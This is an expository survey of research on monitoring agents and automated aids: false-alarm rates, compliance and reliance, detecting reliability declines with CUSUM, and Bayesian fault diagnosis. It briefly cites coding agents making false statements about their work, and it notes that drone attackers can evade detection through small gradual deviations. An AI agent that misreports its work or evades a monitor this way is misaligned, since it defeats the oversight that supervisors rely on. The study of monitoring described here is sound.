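Suppose the monitor with the middle threshold watches an agent for 10,000 hours, 100 of which contain a hazard. The monitor detects 90 of the hazards and gives false alarms in 495 of the 9,900 safe hours. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, about 15%, are true, a share called the alarm's positive predictive value. An alarm is 18 times as likely in a hazardous hour as in a safe one, so by Bayes' rule it raises the odds of a hazard from 1:99 to 18:99, which is the same 15%.

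Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often have low predictive values, because dangerous conditions are rare. About 75% of US tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in a West African air traffic system to be false.

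A 15% chance of a hazard still justifies an hour's inspection if missing the hazard would cause forty hours of rework, but not if it would cause only two.

A second alarm from an independent monitor with the same error rates multiplies the odds of a hazard by 18 again, which raises the probability to about 77%. If the second monitor doesn't sound an alarm, the probability falls to about 2%.

Monitors often share a sensor, a data feed or an underlying language model, and then their errors are not independent. Suppose the second monitor still detects 90% of hazards but also sounds for half of the first monitor's false alarms. Its alarm then multiplies the odds of a hazard by only 1.8, raising the probability from 15% to 25%. If both monitors always sound together, the second alarm adds no information.

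A supervisor also learns from silence. Of the 9,415 silent hours, 10 contain a hazard, so silence lowers the chance of one from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940. The negative predictive value, the share of silent periods that are safe, is 99.9%, but 99% of hours would have been safe with no monitor.

### Hazard, monitor or agent?

A supervisor can conclude from an alarm that there is a hazard now, that the monitor is faulty, or that the agent is faulty. The same alarm can be good evidence for one of these conclusions and almost no evidence for another.

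Suppose one agent in ten is faulty, and faulty agents cause a hazard in 1% of hours while sound ones do so in 0.1%. Over 1,000 hours, the monitor raises about 59 alarms for a faulty agent and 51 for a sound one. One unchecked alarm therefore raises the probability that the agent is faulty only from 10% to 11%. If the supervisor checks and finds a real hazard, the probability rises to 53%. If the alarm is false, the probability stays at about 10%, because the monitor produces false alarms at about the same rate for both kinds of agent.

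A supervisor who counted every alarm as a failure would estimate the sound agent's hazard rate at about 5%, fifty times its true value. Comparing agents by alarm counts can be just as misleading. If a dirty sensor doubled the false-alarm rate to 10%, a sound agent would set off about 101 alarms in 1,000 hours, far more than a faulty agent with a clean sensor would.

People may also fail to judge different devices separately. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants appeared not to form separate opinions of them.

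A supervisor may also make the opposite mistake, concluding that the monitor has deteriorated when the share of true alarms has fallen because the agent improved. With the same monitor, 15% of alarms are true for the faulty agent but fewer than 2% for the sound one, because the sound agent gives the monitor so few hazards to find. *Why better operators receive worse warnings* demonstrated this effect in a process-control experiment with human operators, where a warning meant less when the operator was better.

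A quiet monitor can make an agent look safer than it is. False alarms are so frequent that, with a working monitor, even a sound agent has only about a 0.5% chance of getting through 100 hours without an alarm. Suppose one monitor in a hundred is disconnected and never sounds. After 100 silent hours, the probability that this one is disconnected is about 66%. The probability that the agent is faulty has fallen only from 10% to 8%, whereas a supervisor who assumed the monitor worked would put it at 5%. Supervisors can identify false alarms by checking them, but they may need to plant hazards to find out how many the monitor misses.

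### Compliance and reliance

Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is acting when it sounds, and reliance is taking no precautions when it is silent. Reliance has a narrower meaning here than in general research on trust, where it covers any use of automation.

An ideal supervisor's compliance should depend only on how often alarms are true, and their reliance only on how often silence is safe. Someone whose monitor raises many false alarms but never misses a hazard should therefore doubt its alarms and relax completely when it is quiet.

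People do adjust in roughly this way. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined 22 studies in which people did one task with an automated aid while also doing a second task. For each 10-point rise in the percentage of alarms that were true, people acted on alarms without checking them about 7 points more often. For each 10-point rise in the percentage of silences that were safe, they accepted silence without checking about 9 points more often. The difference between these two effects was not statistically significant. Schuler did not test whether false alarms also make people less willing to accept silence, which is the main point in dispute.

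Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students at the University of Illinois. The students used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which it did in 40 of 80 half-minute trials.

One group had no aid, and another had a perfect aid that gave an alert when the gauge left its range. A third group's aid caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The last two aids were each right in 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

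| Aid | Accuracy of person and aid together ($d'$) | Response time, all failures | Response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| 32 misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

Misses did not reduce compliance. Students whose aid missed failures responded to its alarms as quickly as those with a perfect aid. Students whose aid raised false alarms took about four times as long to respond, apparently because they checked the gauge first, but they still accepted 35% of the false alarms.

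The joystick task produced the more surprising result. The aid with false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until the aid gave an alarm. Yet even before any alarm or failure in a trial, their tracking error averaged 243, compared with 182 for users of the aid that missed failures. The groups with a perfect aid and no aid had errors of 98 and 131, though the report seems to have swapped these two figures. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms had damaged reliance as well as compliance.

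That conclusion is plausible, but the students whose aid gave false alarms may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm, not because they distrusted the aid's silence. Their aid spoke in 72 of 80 trials, so they knew they would almost certainly have to judge the gauge within seconds, and the safe range changed in every trial. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation and doubted it, because these students responded more slowly than the others. But students who prepared early could still have been slow if they checked the gauge again after each alarm. The difference in tracking error between the two groups with unreliable aids was also not statistically significant.

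### Do false alarms damage both?

A later experiment avoided some of these problems. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, asked 60 students in Israel to find the digit 3 in blurred images. In some trials, a red or green light before the image indicated whether the digit was there. The students learned the right answer after every trial. The researchers measured compliance and reliance by how far each light shifted the students' willingness to report the digit, compared with trials without lights.

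Compliance was about the same whether green lights were right 75% or 95% of the time, but reliance depended strongly on how often red lights were right. When 90% of green lights were right, students relied on them if 95% of red lights were right, but showed no reliance if only 75% were.

The proposal that people notice false alarms more easily than misses can't fully explain this result, because the students saw a light and received feedback on every trial. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may pay more attention to alarms anyway, or may fear misses so much that any sign of unreliability makes them stop trusting silence. An experiment by Gérard and Manzey, which Schuler reviews, fits the second idea. People's willingness to act on alarms without checking fell by about 25% when the share of true alarms dropped from 90% to 70%. Their willingness to accept silence fell just as much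 when the share of safe silences dropped from 98% to 93%.

Other results favour separate effects. In Schuler's own experiments, people adapted independently to the accuracy of alarms and of silence. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, even found benefits from a lower threshold. Student pilots kept a simulated aircraft on course while an alert that was right 75% of the time warned them of nearby traffic. In each set of 80 aircraft, the alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in one experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the other. In the experiment with more false alarms, the pilots complied with the alert less but detected conflicts more accurately and flew better.

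How often alerts were false may explain some of the disagreement. In Wickens and Colcombe's second experiment, 72% of the alerts were true, compared with 56% for the aid that raised false alarms in Dixon and colleagues' study. But Wiczorek's students stopped relying on green lights when 75% of red lights were correct, so there is no single level below which reliance disappears. A designer can't assume that an alarm that never misses will let people relax.

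### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is a loss of compliance after many false alarms. People may respond more slowly, as Dixon's students did, or not at all. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites estimates that 80% to 99% of hospital alarms are false or clinically insignificant, and describes staff who silence, disable or ignore them.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested the cry-wolf effect in a controlled experiment. Participants used a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid to decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice. The experiment involved 354 people and found a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

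Reducing false alarms may not restore compliance with warnings. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people watching road scenes ignored warnings that included false alarms, whether reliability was high or low. Results from earlier simulator studies differ on how much reliability matters.

The effect can also be absent in real work. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts that warned US controllers of aircraft coming too close together. Of these, 47% were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers did not ignore true alerts or respond to them late more often, and aircraft did not lose their required separation more often.

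Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, so many of them were probably using it as a backup to their own view of the traffic. A supervisor who looks at an agent only when an alarm sounds has no such view, so the result may not apply. Participants in laboratory studies ignored far fewer alarms when they could check them.

People may not respond to an alarm because it is a nuisance, not because they are ignoring a real hazard. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route control were nuisances. They based this partly on how often and when controllers responded. This method is reasonable if controllers usually know which alerts matter, but if a tired controller ignored a true alert, it would count that alert as a nuisance.

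### How reliable must an aid be?

An unreliable alarm can be worse than none if it distracts or misleads people. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated the reliability below which an aid does more harm than good, where reliability is the share of all cases the aid gets right. They took 35 comparisons between people with and without an imperfect aid, scored each by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance, and fitted a line relating the scores to reliability. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% interval of 63% to 77%. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at around 75%.

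Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured the size of each benefit or harm, not just whether it was statistically significant. Their fitted line showed zero benefit at 65% reliability, with a 95% interval from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in benefit.

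Every harmful effect in their data came from two studies by the same research group, one of them a published version of Dixon and colleagues' experiment. Without those two studies, there would have been no crossing point to estimate. The data show that more reliable aids tend to help more, but they are weak evidence for any particular cut-off.

Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, also found benefits near the supposed limit. They gave four groups of students in a flight simulation alarms that caught 69%, 75%, 88% or 94% of critical events and raised no false alarms. All four did better on the monitored task than a group with no alarm. The group with the least reliable alarm had to watch the gauges more closely and did relatively worse on another task. "Reliability" in this study meant the detection rate, so the result doesn't show how people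 would perform with an alarm that made as many errors by raising false alarms.

Even a very good aid may help less than it should. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people worked with an aid whose $d'$ was 3, about as sensitive as the monitor with 90% detection and 5% false alarms. Their performance with the aid was close to the predictions of the least efficient models of how people could combine its judgement with their own. Wiczorek's students would have done better if they had only followed the lights.

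A cut-off in overall reliability is also nearly useless when hazards are rare. If hazards occur in 1% of hours, the monitor whose alarms are true 15% of the time is still right in 95% of hours, but a monitor that never sounded would be right in 99%. Dixon's trials contained a failure half the time, so a score of 60% there is not comparable to 60% where hazards are rare.

Rein and colleagues faced this problem when they assessed a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The program easily passed the 65% mark when they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly left unflagged, and failed when they counted none. They concluded that a correct silence should improve an alarm's score only if it gives the controller useful information, and that controllers would have to help decide which silences do that.

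## Can people notice that an agent has become less reliable?

When an agent gets worse without setting off any alarm, the only sign may be that it makes errors slightly more often. The students who rated the ship classifier lowered their ratings after such a decline, but their ratings lagged behind it. A supervisor who wants the agent repaired has to go further and declare that it has become less reliable, at the risk of being wrong.

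### Reporting a decline

Tan, Xu and Ma studied when people report that an automated aid has become less reliable in *Can humans timely and accurately perceive silent failures in automated decision aids?* Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was normally right 75% or 90% of the time. Each person completed twelve scenarios. In each scenario, they had 60 to 100 training trials at the aid's normal reliability, then 100 trials in which its reliability either stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants checked each of the aid's answers and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that its reliability had lastingly declined.

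In the original analysis, larger losses led to earlier and more accurate reports. A 90% start made reports slower but more accurate. The reanalysis asked how large a loss had to be before people reported it. For each starting level and number of trials, it fitted a curve

$$P(\text{report}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta L)}}$$

where $L$ is the loss in percentage points, $\alpha$ describes how readily people report a decline when there is none, and $\beta$ describes how strongly their reports depend on the loss. The loss that gives a 50% chance of a report is $-\alpha/\beta$, which the researchers call the detection threshold. The table shows the thresholds, along with the chance of a report with no decline at all, which follows from setting $L$ to zero.

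| Trials so far | Threshold, 75% start | Threshold, 90% start | False reports, 75% start | False reports, 90% start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points | 2% | 1% |
| 40 | 10.1 | 9.7 | 7% | 2% |
| 60 | 6.4 | 7.1 | 14% | 4% |
| 80 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 22% | 6% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 31% | 9% |

The thresholds after 20 trials are extrapolations, because nobody saw a loss of more than 10 points. The difference between the two starting levels is statistically clear only after 80 and 100 trials.

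After 100 trials, people seem to be better at noticing a decline in the less reliable aid, because they had an even chance of reporting a loss of only 2.5 points. But they were also more than three times as likely to report a decline that had not happened. The low threshold may therefore not reflect better detection, since someone who reported declines at random would also have a low threshold if they did so often enough.

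The curves separate the two effects. After 100 trials, $\beta$ was 0.31 for the 75% start and 0.51 for the 90% start, so reports depended less on the true loss when the aid started out worse. If participants had been as cautious with the 75% aid as with the 90% one, making false reports in 9% of cases with $\beta$ still at 0.31, their threshold would have been 7.6 points instead of 2.5. The low threshold therefore reflects readiness to report, which involves the same trade-off as setting an alarm.

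Tan and colleagues suggest that a good start makes people treat early errors as chance, which fits the lower rate of false reports. Treating them this way isn't necessarily a mistake, because a few errors usually are due to chance.

### How much evidence a decline leaves

Suppose an aid's failure rate rises from 10% to 15%. Each trial then adds, on average,

$$0.15\,\ln\frac{0.15}{0.10} + 0.85\,\ln\frac{0.85}{0.90} \approx 0.012$$

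nats to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of a decline. After 100 trials the total is about 1.2 nats, a likelihood ratio of only 3.4. If a decline and no decline were equally probable beforehand, a typical run would leave the probability of a decline at about 77%. Reaching a ratio of 20 would take about 245 trials.

If the error rate rises to 20%, each trial provides about 0.044 nats of evidence on average. The typical likelihood ratio after 100 trials is about 85, and reaching a ratio of 20 takes fewer than 70 trials. Doubling the size of the drop in reliability nearly quadruples the evidence per trial.

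The same losses are harder to detect when the agent starts at 75%, because a few extra errors stand out less among many. A 5-point loss yields 0.006 nats per trial and a 10-point loss yields 0.025, each roughly half as much as from a 90% start. An ideal observer would therefore need a larger loss to reach the same confidence.

### The cumulative-sum test

These figures assume that the supervisor knows when the decline would have started. Usually nobody does, and a long good record from before the change can hide the errors after it. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, deals with this by discarding evidence that the agent is fine. For a fall from 90% to 80% reliability, it works as follows:

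1. Start a running total at zero.
2. After each failure, add $\ln(0.20/0.10)$, or 0.69, because a failure is twice as likely after the fall.
3. After each success, subtract $\ln(0.90/0.80)$, or 0.12, because a success is slightly less likely after the fall.
4. If the total drops below zero, set it back to zero.
5. Report a decline when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

In symbols, with $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the probability of outcome $x_n$ before and after the change,

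$$S_n = \max\left(0,\; S_{n-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(x_n)}{p_0(x_n)}\right)$$

If the agent fails on every tenth task, nine successes more than cancel each failure, and the total keeps returning to zero. If it fails on every fifth task, four successes cancel only 0.47 of the 0.69 that each failure adds, so the total climbs by about 0.22 every five tasks. More generally, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) shows that the average step is negative before the change and positive after it. Because the total resets to zero, a thousand earlier successes can't delay the report.

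A low threshold gives quick reports but many false ones. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) measures this trade-off by the average time to a false report when nothing changes and the longest average delay after a change, across all possible change times and earlier records. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) cites a proof that, for any given limit on false reports, CUSUM has the shortest such delay of all possible tests.

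Suppose the threshold allows an average of one false report per 1,000 trials. Just under 10% of 100-trial sessions would then contain one, which is close to the rate for Tan's participants with the 90% aid. By a standard approximation, CUSUM's average delay is then about 60 trials when reliability falls to 80% and about 140 when it falls to 85%. The simpler formula in the 2023 paper divides the logarithm of the time between false reports by the evidence per trial. It gives delays of about 160 and 560 trials, which are too long because the formula becomes accurate only when false reports are extremely rare.

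CUSUM also has to be designed for a fall of a particular size. If reliability falls to 85%, the score of a version designed for a fall to 80% rises by only about 0.004 per trial on average, so it may take far longer to respond than a version designed for the smaller fall. The test also requires the failure rate before the fall, which is hard to estimate from a short training period. Six errors in 60 training trials are compatible with any rate from about 4% to 20%, although Tan's participants saw only two starting levels across twelve scenarios and could have learned them.

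### Comparing people with the limit

When a decline begins on the first of 100 trials, errors are independent, and the old failure rate is known, the best rule is to count the errors and report a decline when there are too many. This rule's performance is the upper limit for any observer. With the 90% aid, a threshold of 15 errors gives false reports 7% of the time, and a threshold of 14 gives them 12% of the time. Using each threshold some of the time can match the participants' false-report rate of 9%. The table compares the limit with the fitted curves after 100 trials.

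| Change in reliability | Reports by the average participant | Most reports possible with the same rate of false reports |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 55% | 57% |
| 90% to 80% | 94% | 93% |
| 75% to 70% | 68% | 74% |
| 75% to 65% | 91% | 95% |

A participant of average readiness to report missed 45% of the drops in reliability from 90% to 85%. The best rule would have missed 43%, so nearly all of these misses came from scarce data. More attention or better training could not have prevented them without more false reports or more trials.

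The match is suspiciously good, since people also had to find the aid's errors by inspecting screens themselves. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the fitted curve after 60 trials is even above the limit, at 79% compared with 69%. The curve may be too steep, or the experiment may have spread the aid's errors more evenly than chance would. If the errors were spread more evenly, careful counting could have caught more declines than the table's limit implies, and participants would deserve more of the blame for those they missed.

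People differed greatly in how readily they reported a decline. With the 90% aid, someone one standard deviation more willing than average would catch 89% of the 5-point falls, but would also report a decline in 39% of the cases without one. Someone one standard deviation less willing than average would catch only 16% of those falls, but would make false reports only 1% of the time.

These differences make an organisation with many supervisors worse at detecting falls in reliability. Under the model, people on average make false reports in about 18% of cases and report about 53% of 5-point falls. If everyone counted errors and used the same cut-off, they would catch about 73% with the same rate of false reports. Most of that gap comes from inconsistent standards, which an agreed rule could fix without anyone becoming more perceptive.

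### Deciding after six observations

Tan's experiment ended after 100 trials. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024) let people watch for as long as they liked. Twenty students wore virtual-reality headsets and watched a robot arm sort objects into two bins, one every four seconds. Its reliability began at 25%, 50% or 75%. Students pressed a button when they felt they understood this level, and the reliability then either changed to another of the three levels or stayed the same. They pressed again when they noticed a change and once more when they were confident of the new level, then said whether reliability had risen or fallen. They could also answer that it had not changed.

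These changes were far larger than those in the scratch task, but students often misjudged them. They answered correctly in 67% of trials with a 50-point change, 48% with a 25-point change and 36% with no change. Guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time. Students reported a change in nearly two-thirds of the trials that had none, though it was reasonable to expect one because most trials contained a change.

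The median student also stopped early, confident of the new level after only five to seven objects, depending on the condition. Furuya and colleagues compared the answers with a simple counting rule. If the robot starts at 50% and the student sees six more objects, the rule is to report a rise after four or more successes, a fall after two or fewer, and no change after exactly three. When a rise, a fall and no change are equally likely, this is the best possible rule for six objects.

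| Change from 50% | Students correct | Counting rule, six objects |
|---|---|---|
| Fall to 25% | 47% | 83% |
| No change | 23% | 31% |
| Rise to 75% | 50% | 83% |
| Average | 40% | 66% |

Six objects are too few for good answers, since even the counting rule is wrong a third of the time with that many. But the students had so little data because they chose to stop watching. After twenty objects, or 80 seconds, the counting rule would have been right about 84% of the time. Students who watched for longer gave more correct answers.

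The rule uses the same small number of objects as the students did, so that number alone can't explain the difference between 40% and 66%. Part of the difference probably comes from the first stage, because the robot's 50% reliability is built into the rule, whereas students had to learn it by watching. The researchers did not record how long students spent on that stage. If students were as hasty there as in the second stage, they may have been comparing one poor estimate with another.

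The timing of the button presses also suggests that students responded before they had enough evidence. An observer using CUSUM would notice a 50-point change much sooner than a 25-point one, but the students took about as long to respond whatever the size of the change, even when there was none. Furuya and colleagues conclude that a few observations push people over an internal threshold that is well below what the statistics would justify. Fatigue or impatience may have contributed, because each student completed 37 trials and decided when each one ended.

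Tan's participants faced a limit that no skill could remove, whereas Furuya's students could have had better evidence by spending another minute. Real supervisors can be in either position. Someone who reviews twenty jobs a week can't expect to notice a 5-point decline within a month, but someone with thousands of logged outcomes can, if they look at enough of them.

### When the drop comes

The timing of a drop in reliability may matter as well as its size. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) examined this with people operating a real robot on a slalom course. Operators could let the robot drive itself or share control with it, while a second task kept them busy. The robot's autonomous driving became unreliable at preset places early, in the middle or late in the run. After each wrong turn, an audio message gave the number of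 wrong turns so far and the penalty.

When reliability dropped in the middle of a run, operators changed modes more often, but took twice as long to switch away from autonomy as they did after an early drop. A good early record may have reassured them. However, *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, a second analysis by Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, found that among switches that followed a warning, operators took longest to leave autonomy when the drop came early. That result rests on only 39 of the 400 switches, and the two analyses together don't establish which timing is worst.

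Even an ideal observer would find it hard to recognise an early drop in reliability, because there is not yet a baseline to compare it with.

Operators who had received more warnings before switching trusted the robot less, yet spent more time in full autonomy. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people who face repeated failures can't tell the robot's mistakes from their own, and so accept the easier way of driving. Desai and colleagues also found that operators' trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. A simpler explanation for the link between warnings and autonomy is that an operator who leaves an unreliable robot in charge will hear more warnings about its wrong turns.

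In a later experiment, reported in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) measured trust during the run. Trust fell after early drops in reliability, but ratings taken at the end did not show this. An operator may therefore notice a decline without showing it in a later questionnaire. Switching to manual control is an equally uncertain sign, because a busy operator may notice every wrong turn and still leave the robot in charge when the second task leaves no time to drive.

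## What does the kind of failure reveal about the underlying fault?

A supervisor who has concluded that an agent fails too often still needs to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause. Suppose a warehouse robot fails 10% of its picks, and a worn gripper and faulty vision software are equally likely causes. With a worn gripper, it drops nine objects in every hundred picks and takes one wrong object. With faulty vision, it drops two and takes eight wrong ones. The supervisor can't distinguish these faults by counting failures, since both produce ten. But a drop is 4.5 times as likely with a worn gripper, so one drop raises the probability of that fault from 50% to 82%. Three failures that are all drops raise it to 99%, while one drop and one wrong object lower it from 50% to 36%.

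This is Bayes' rule applied to hazard types. If $h$ is a type and $x$ is the kind of failure observed, then

$$P(h \mid x) = \frac{P(h)\,P(x \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(x \mid h')}$$

The supervisor needs to know how often each fault produces each kind of failure, usually from records of past repairs. Those records have to distinguish kinds of incident, as Yan and colleagues did when they separated coding agents' wrong actions from their false statements. The formula also divides all the probability among the listed faults, so if the real cause is an unlisted one, such as a loose camera, the supervisor can become very confident in the wrong diagnosis.

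### Several alarms and several hazards

Diagnosis is harder when several hazards can occur at once and each can set off several alarms. In *ALARMS*, Carlin, Schurr and Marecki (2012) worked on this problem for NASA. They identified 60 aircraft subsystems and 20 hazards, and recorded which subsystems could issue an alert for which hazard. They then built a Bayesian network, a model in which hazards cause alerts with given probabilities, which a computer can use to infer the likely hazards from the alerts.

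Their network uses a rule called noisy-OR. Each hazard that is present has its own independent chance of setting off an alarm, and the alarm stays silent only if none of them does. In the common version that also allows for false alarms,

$$P(\text{alarm } j \text{ is silent}) = (1-b_j)\prod_{i \text{ present}} (1-q_{ij})$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the probability that hazard $i$ sets off alarm $j$, and $b_j$ is the probability that the alarm sounds for no listed reason. The rule saves a great deal of work. With 20 hazards there are more than a million possible combinations, and a full table would need a probability for each one. Noisy-OR needs only 21 numbers per alarm.

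In the project's table, the ice-protection system can issue alerts for bad weather or a system failure, while the en-route navigation radio can issue them for a system failure but not for bad weather. As an illustration, suppose bad weather is present 5% of the time and a system failure 1% of the time, independently. Bad weather has a 50% chance of setting off the ice alarm. A system failure has a 60% chance of setting off the ice alarm and a 70% chance of setting off the radio alarm. Each alarm also has a 1% chance of sounding for no listed reason.

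| Alarms sounding | Probability of bad weather | Probability of a system failure |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| Ice only | 69% | 5% |
| Radio only | 2.6% | 22% |
| Both | 11% | 93% |

When only the ice alarm sounds, bad weather is the likely cause. If the radio alarm then sounds too, the probability of bad weather falls from 69% to 11%, even though weather doesn't affect the radio. A system failure would explain both alarms, so the pilot no longer needs bad weather to explain the first one, an inference statisticians call "explaining away."

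The same reasoning can clear an agent of blame. If a coding agent's tests fail, the agent may have written bad code or the test server may be broken. If other agents' tests then fail on the same server, the server becomes the more likely cause, and the first agent's failed tests become weaker evidence against it.

Under noisy-OR, a hazard can only make an alarm more likely. But a power failure that disconnects a sensor makes an alarm less likely, and a supervisor who used noisy-OR would take the silence as a sign that nothing was wrong. In a demonstration by Carlin and colleagues, their system diagnosed problems with four alerting systems and two hazards in under a second, which is fast enough for a cockpit. The demonstration does not show how often the diagnoses would be right.

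### Slips, lapses and mistakes

People also draw different conclusions from different kinds of failure, though a diagnosis of the fault would not necessarily support those conclusions. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a disposable water bottle in the bin. They borrowed three categories from the study of human error: slips, in which the plan is right but the movement goes wrong; lapses, in which the agent loses the plan partway through; and mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong.

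Each person first saw one of eleven videos: five showed a failure, five showed the same failures followed immediately by a success, and one showed only a success. Everyone then saw two more successes. Before each video, participants bet $2 of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers counted confidence in the coin as negative, which gave a scale of perceived reliability from −5 to 5. The table shows how much average perceived reliability changed after the first video.

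| What the robot did first | Change if the video ended there | Change if a success followed |
|---|---|---|
| Slip: pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Lapse: froze beside the bottle | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Mistake: put a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Mistake: put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Mistake: put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| No failure | – | +1.31 |

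Slips did the most damage and mistakes the least, but the evidence for a difference is weak. The five failures differed with a p-value of 0.034, which rose to 0.068 after the researchers corrected for running three tests. Much of the difference comes from the thermos video, and 42% of its viewers thought the robot had succeeded. Chance could plausibly explain the differences among the other four failures, according to a rough calculation from the published averages and standard errors.

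If people do forgive mistakes more easily, their reasons are understandable. One participant wrote that the robot had moved the stapler successfully and so was clearly capable, but might not pick the right item next time. This diagnosis is sensible, since the video is evidence that the gripper works. But a working gripper is a poor reason to bet on the robot, because a robot that can't recognise the bottle will fail at this task just as surely as one that can't hold it. A mistake can also do more harm than a slip. The slip left the bottle on the table, whereas in the thermos mistake, the robot threw away something its owner presumably wanted to keep.

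A success soon restored most of the robot's perceived reliability. When the robot recovered within the first video, the change in perceived reliability was statistically indistinguishable from the change after a plain success. This is reasonable if the supervisor cares only whether the job gets done, but not if each failed attempt could break something. After the two further successes, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. However, people whose first video ended in failure still finished lower, at 3.88 on average compared with 4.58 for the rest.

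### Telling a hacked drone from a healthy one

Some faults produce no visible failure until it is too late. In a GPS spoofing attack, someone sends a drone false satellite signals so that it misjudges its position and flies off course. The operator's map shows the position the drone reports, so the drone may seem to be on course. But its camera still films the ground below, and if the picture doesn't match the map, the operator has good evidence of an attack.

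In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can make this comparison while busy with other work. Thirty-six operators each flew two simulated missions, one with three drones and one with six. They guided the drones around hazards, counted road intersections in camera images, and checked any drone that an alert flagged as possibly hacked. Just under half of the alerts were false.

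Operators recognised 78% of the real attacks and wrongly judged the drone to be hacked after 16% of the false alerts. A hacked drone was therefore about five times as likely as a healthy one to be judged hacked. If real attacks were rare, such a judgement would be less likely to be correct.

The operators compared road patterns in 59% of 641 checks and got 15% of those wrong. They got 20% wrong when they used changes in terrain and 19% wrong when they used landmarks. These differences could be due to chance, and operators may have used roads where the comparison was easy anyway. Operators who spent longer on their checks tended to get fewer right, perhaps because difficult comparisons take longer.

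The experiment probably overstates how well people would detect a careful attacker. An alert told operators which drone to examine, and the simulated attacks turned the drone by at least 30 degrees. Elfar and colleagues point out that an attacker can escape automatic detection by adding small deviations over time. Human help would be most valuable against such attacks, but a slight mismatch between camera and map is also harder for a person to see. They propose planning routes over places where the comparison is easier and advising the operator when to check.

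The same group (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) also fitted hidden Markov models to the operators' behaviour in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*. These models infer what an operator is doing from a sequence of on-screen actions, so the hidden state belongs to the supervisor instead of the agent. The operators had two dominant strategies for detecting attacks, which did not differ significantly in how often they led to the right answer. With 36 operators, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

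### From one task to another

A supervisor rarely sees an agent attempt every task it might be given, so must generalise from the tasks it has done. With people, the difficulty of a failed task is a good guide to ability. Suppose strong mathematics students get 98% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, while weak students get 80% and 10%. A weak student is then ten times as likely as a strong one to fail an easy question, but only 1.8 times as likely to fail a hard one.

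Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people apply the same reasoning to AI, using human difficulty in place of the AI's own. In their model, the difficulty that a person attributes to an AI on task $t$ is

$$\tilde{\delta}_A(t) = \lambda\,\delta_H(t) + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_A(t)$$

where $\delta_H$ is the difficulty for humans, $\delta_A$ is the true difficulty for the AI, and $\lambda$ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1.

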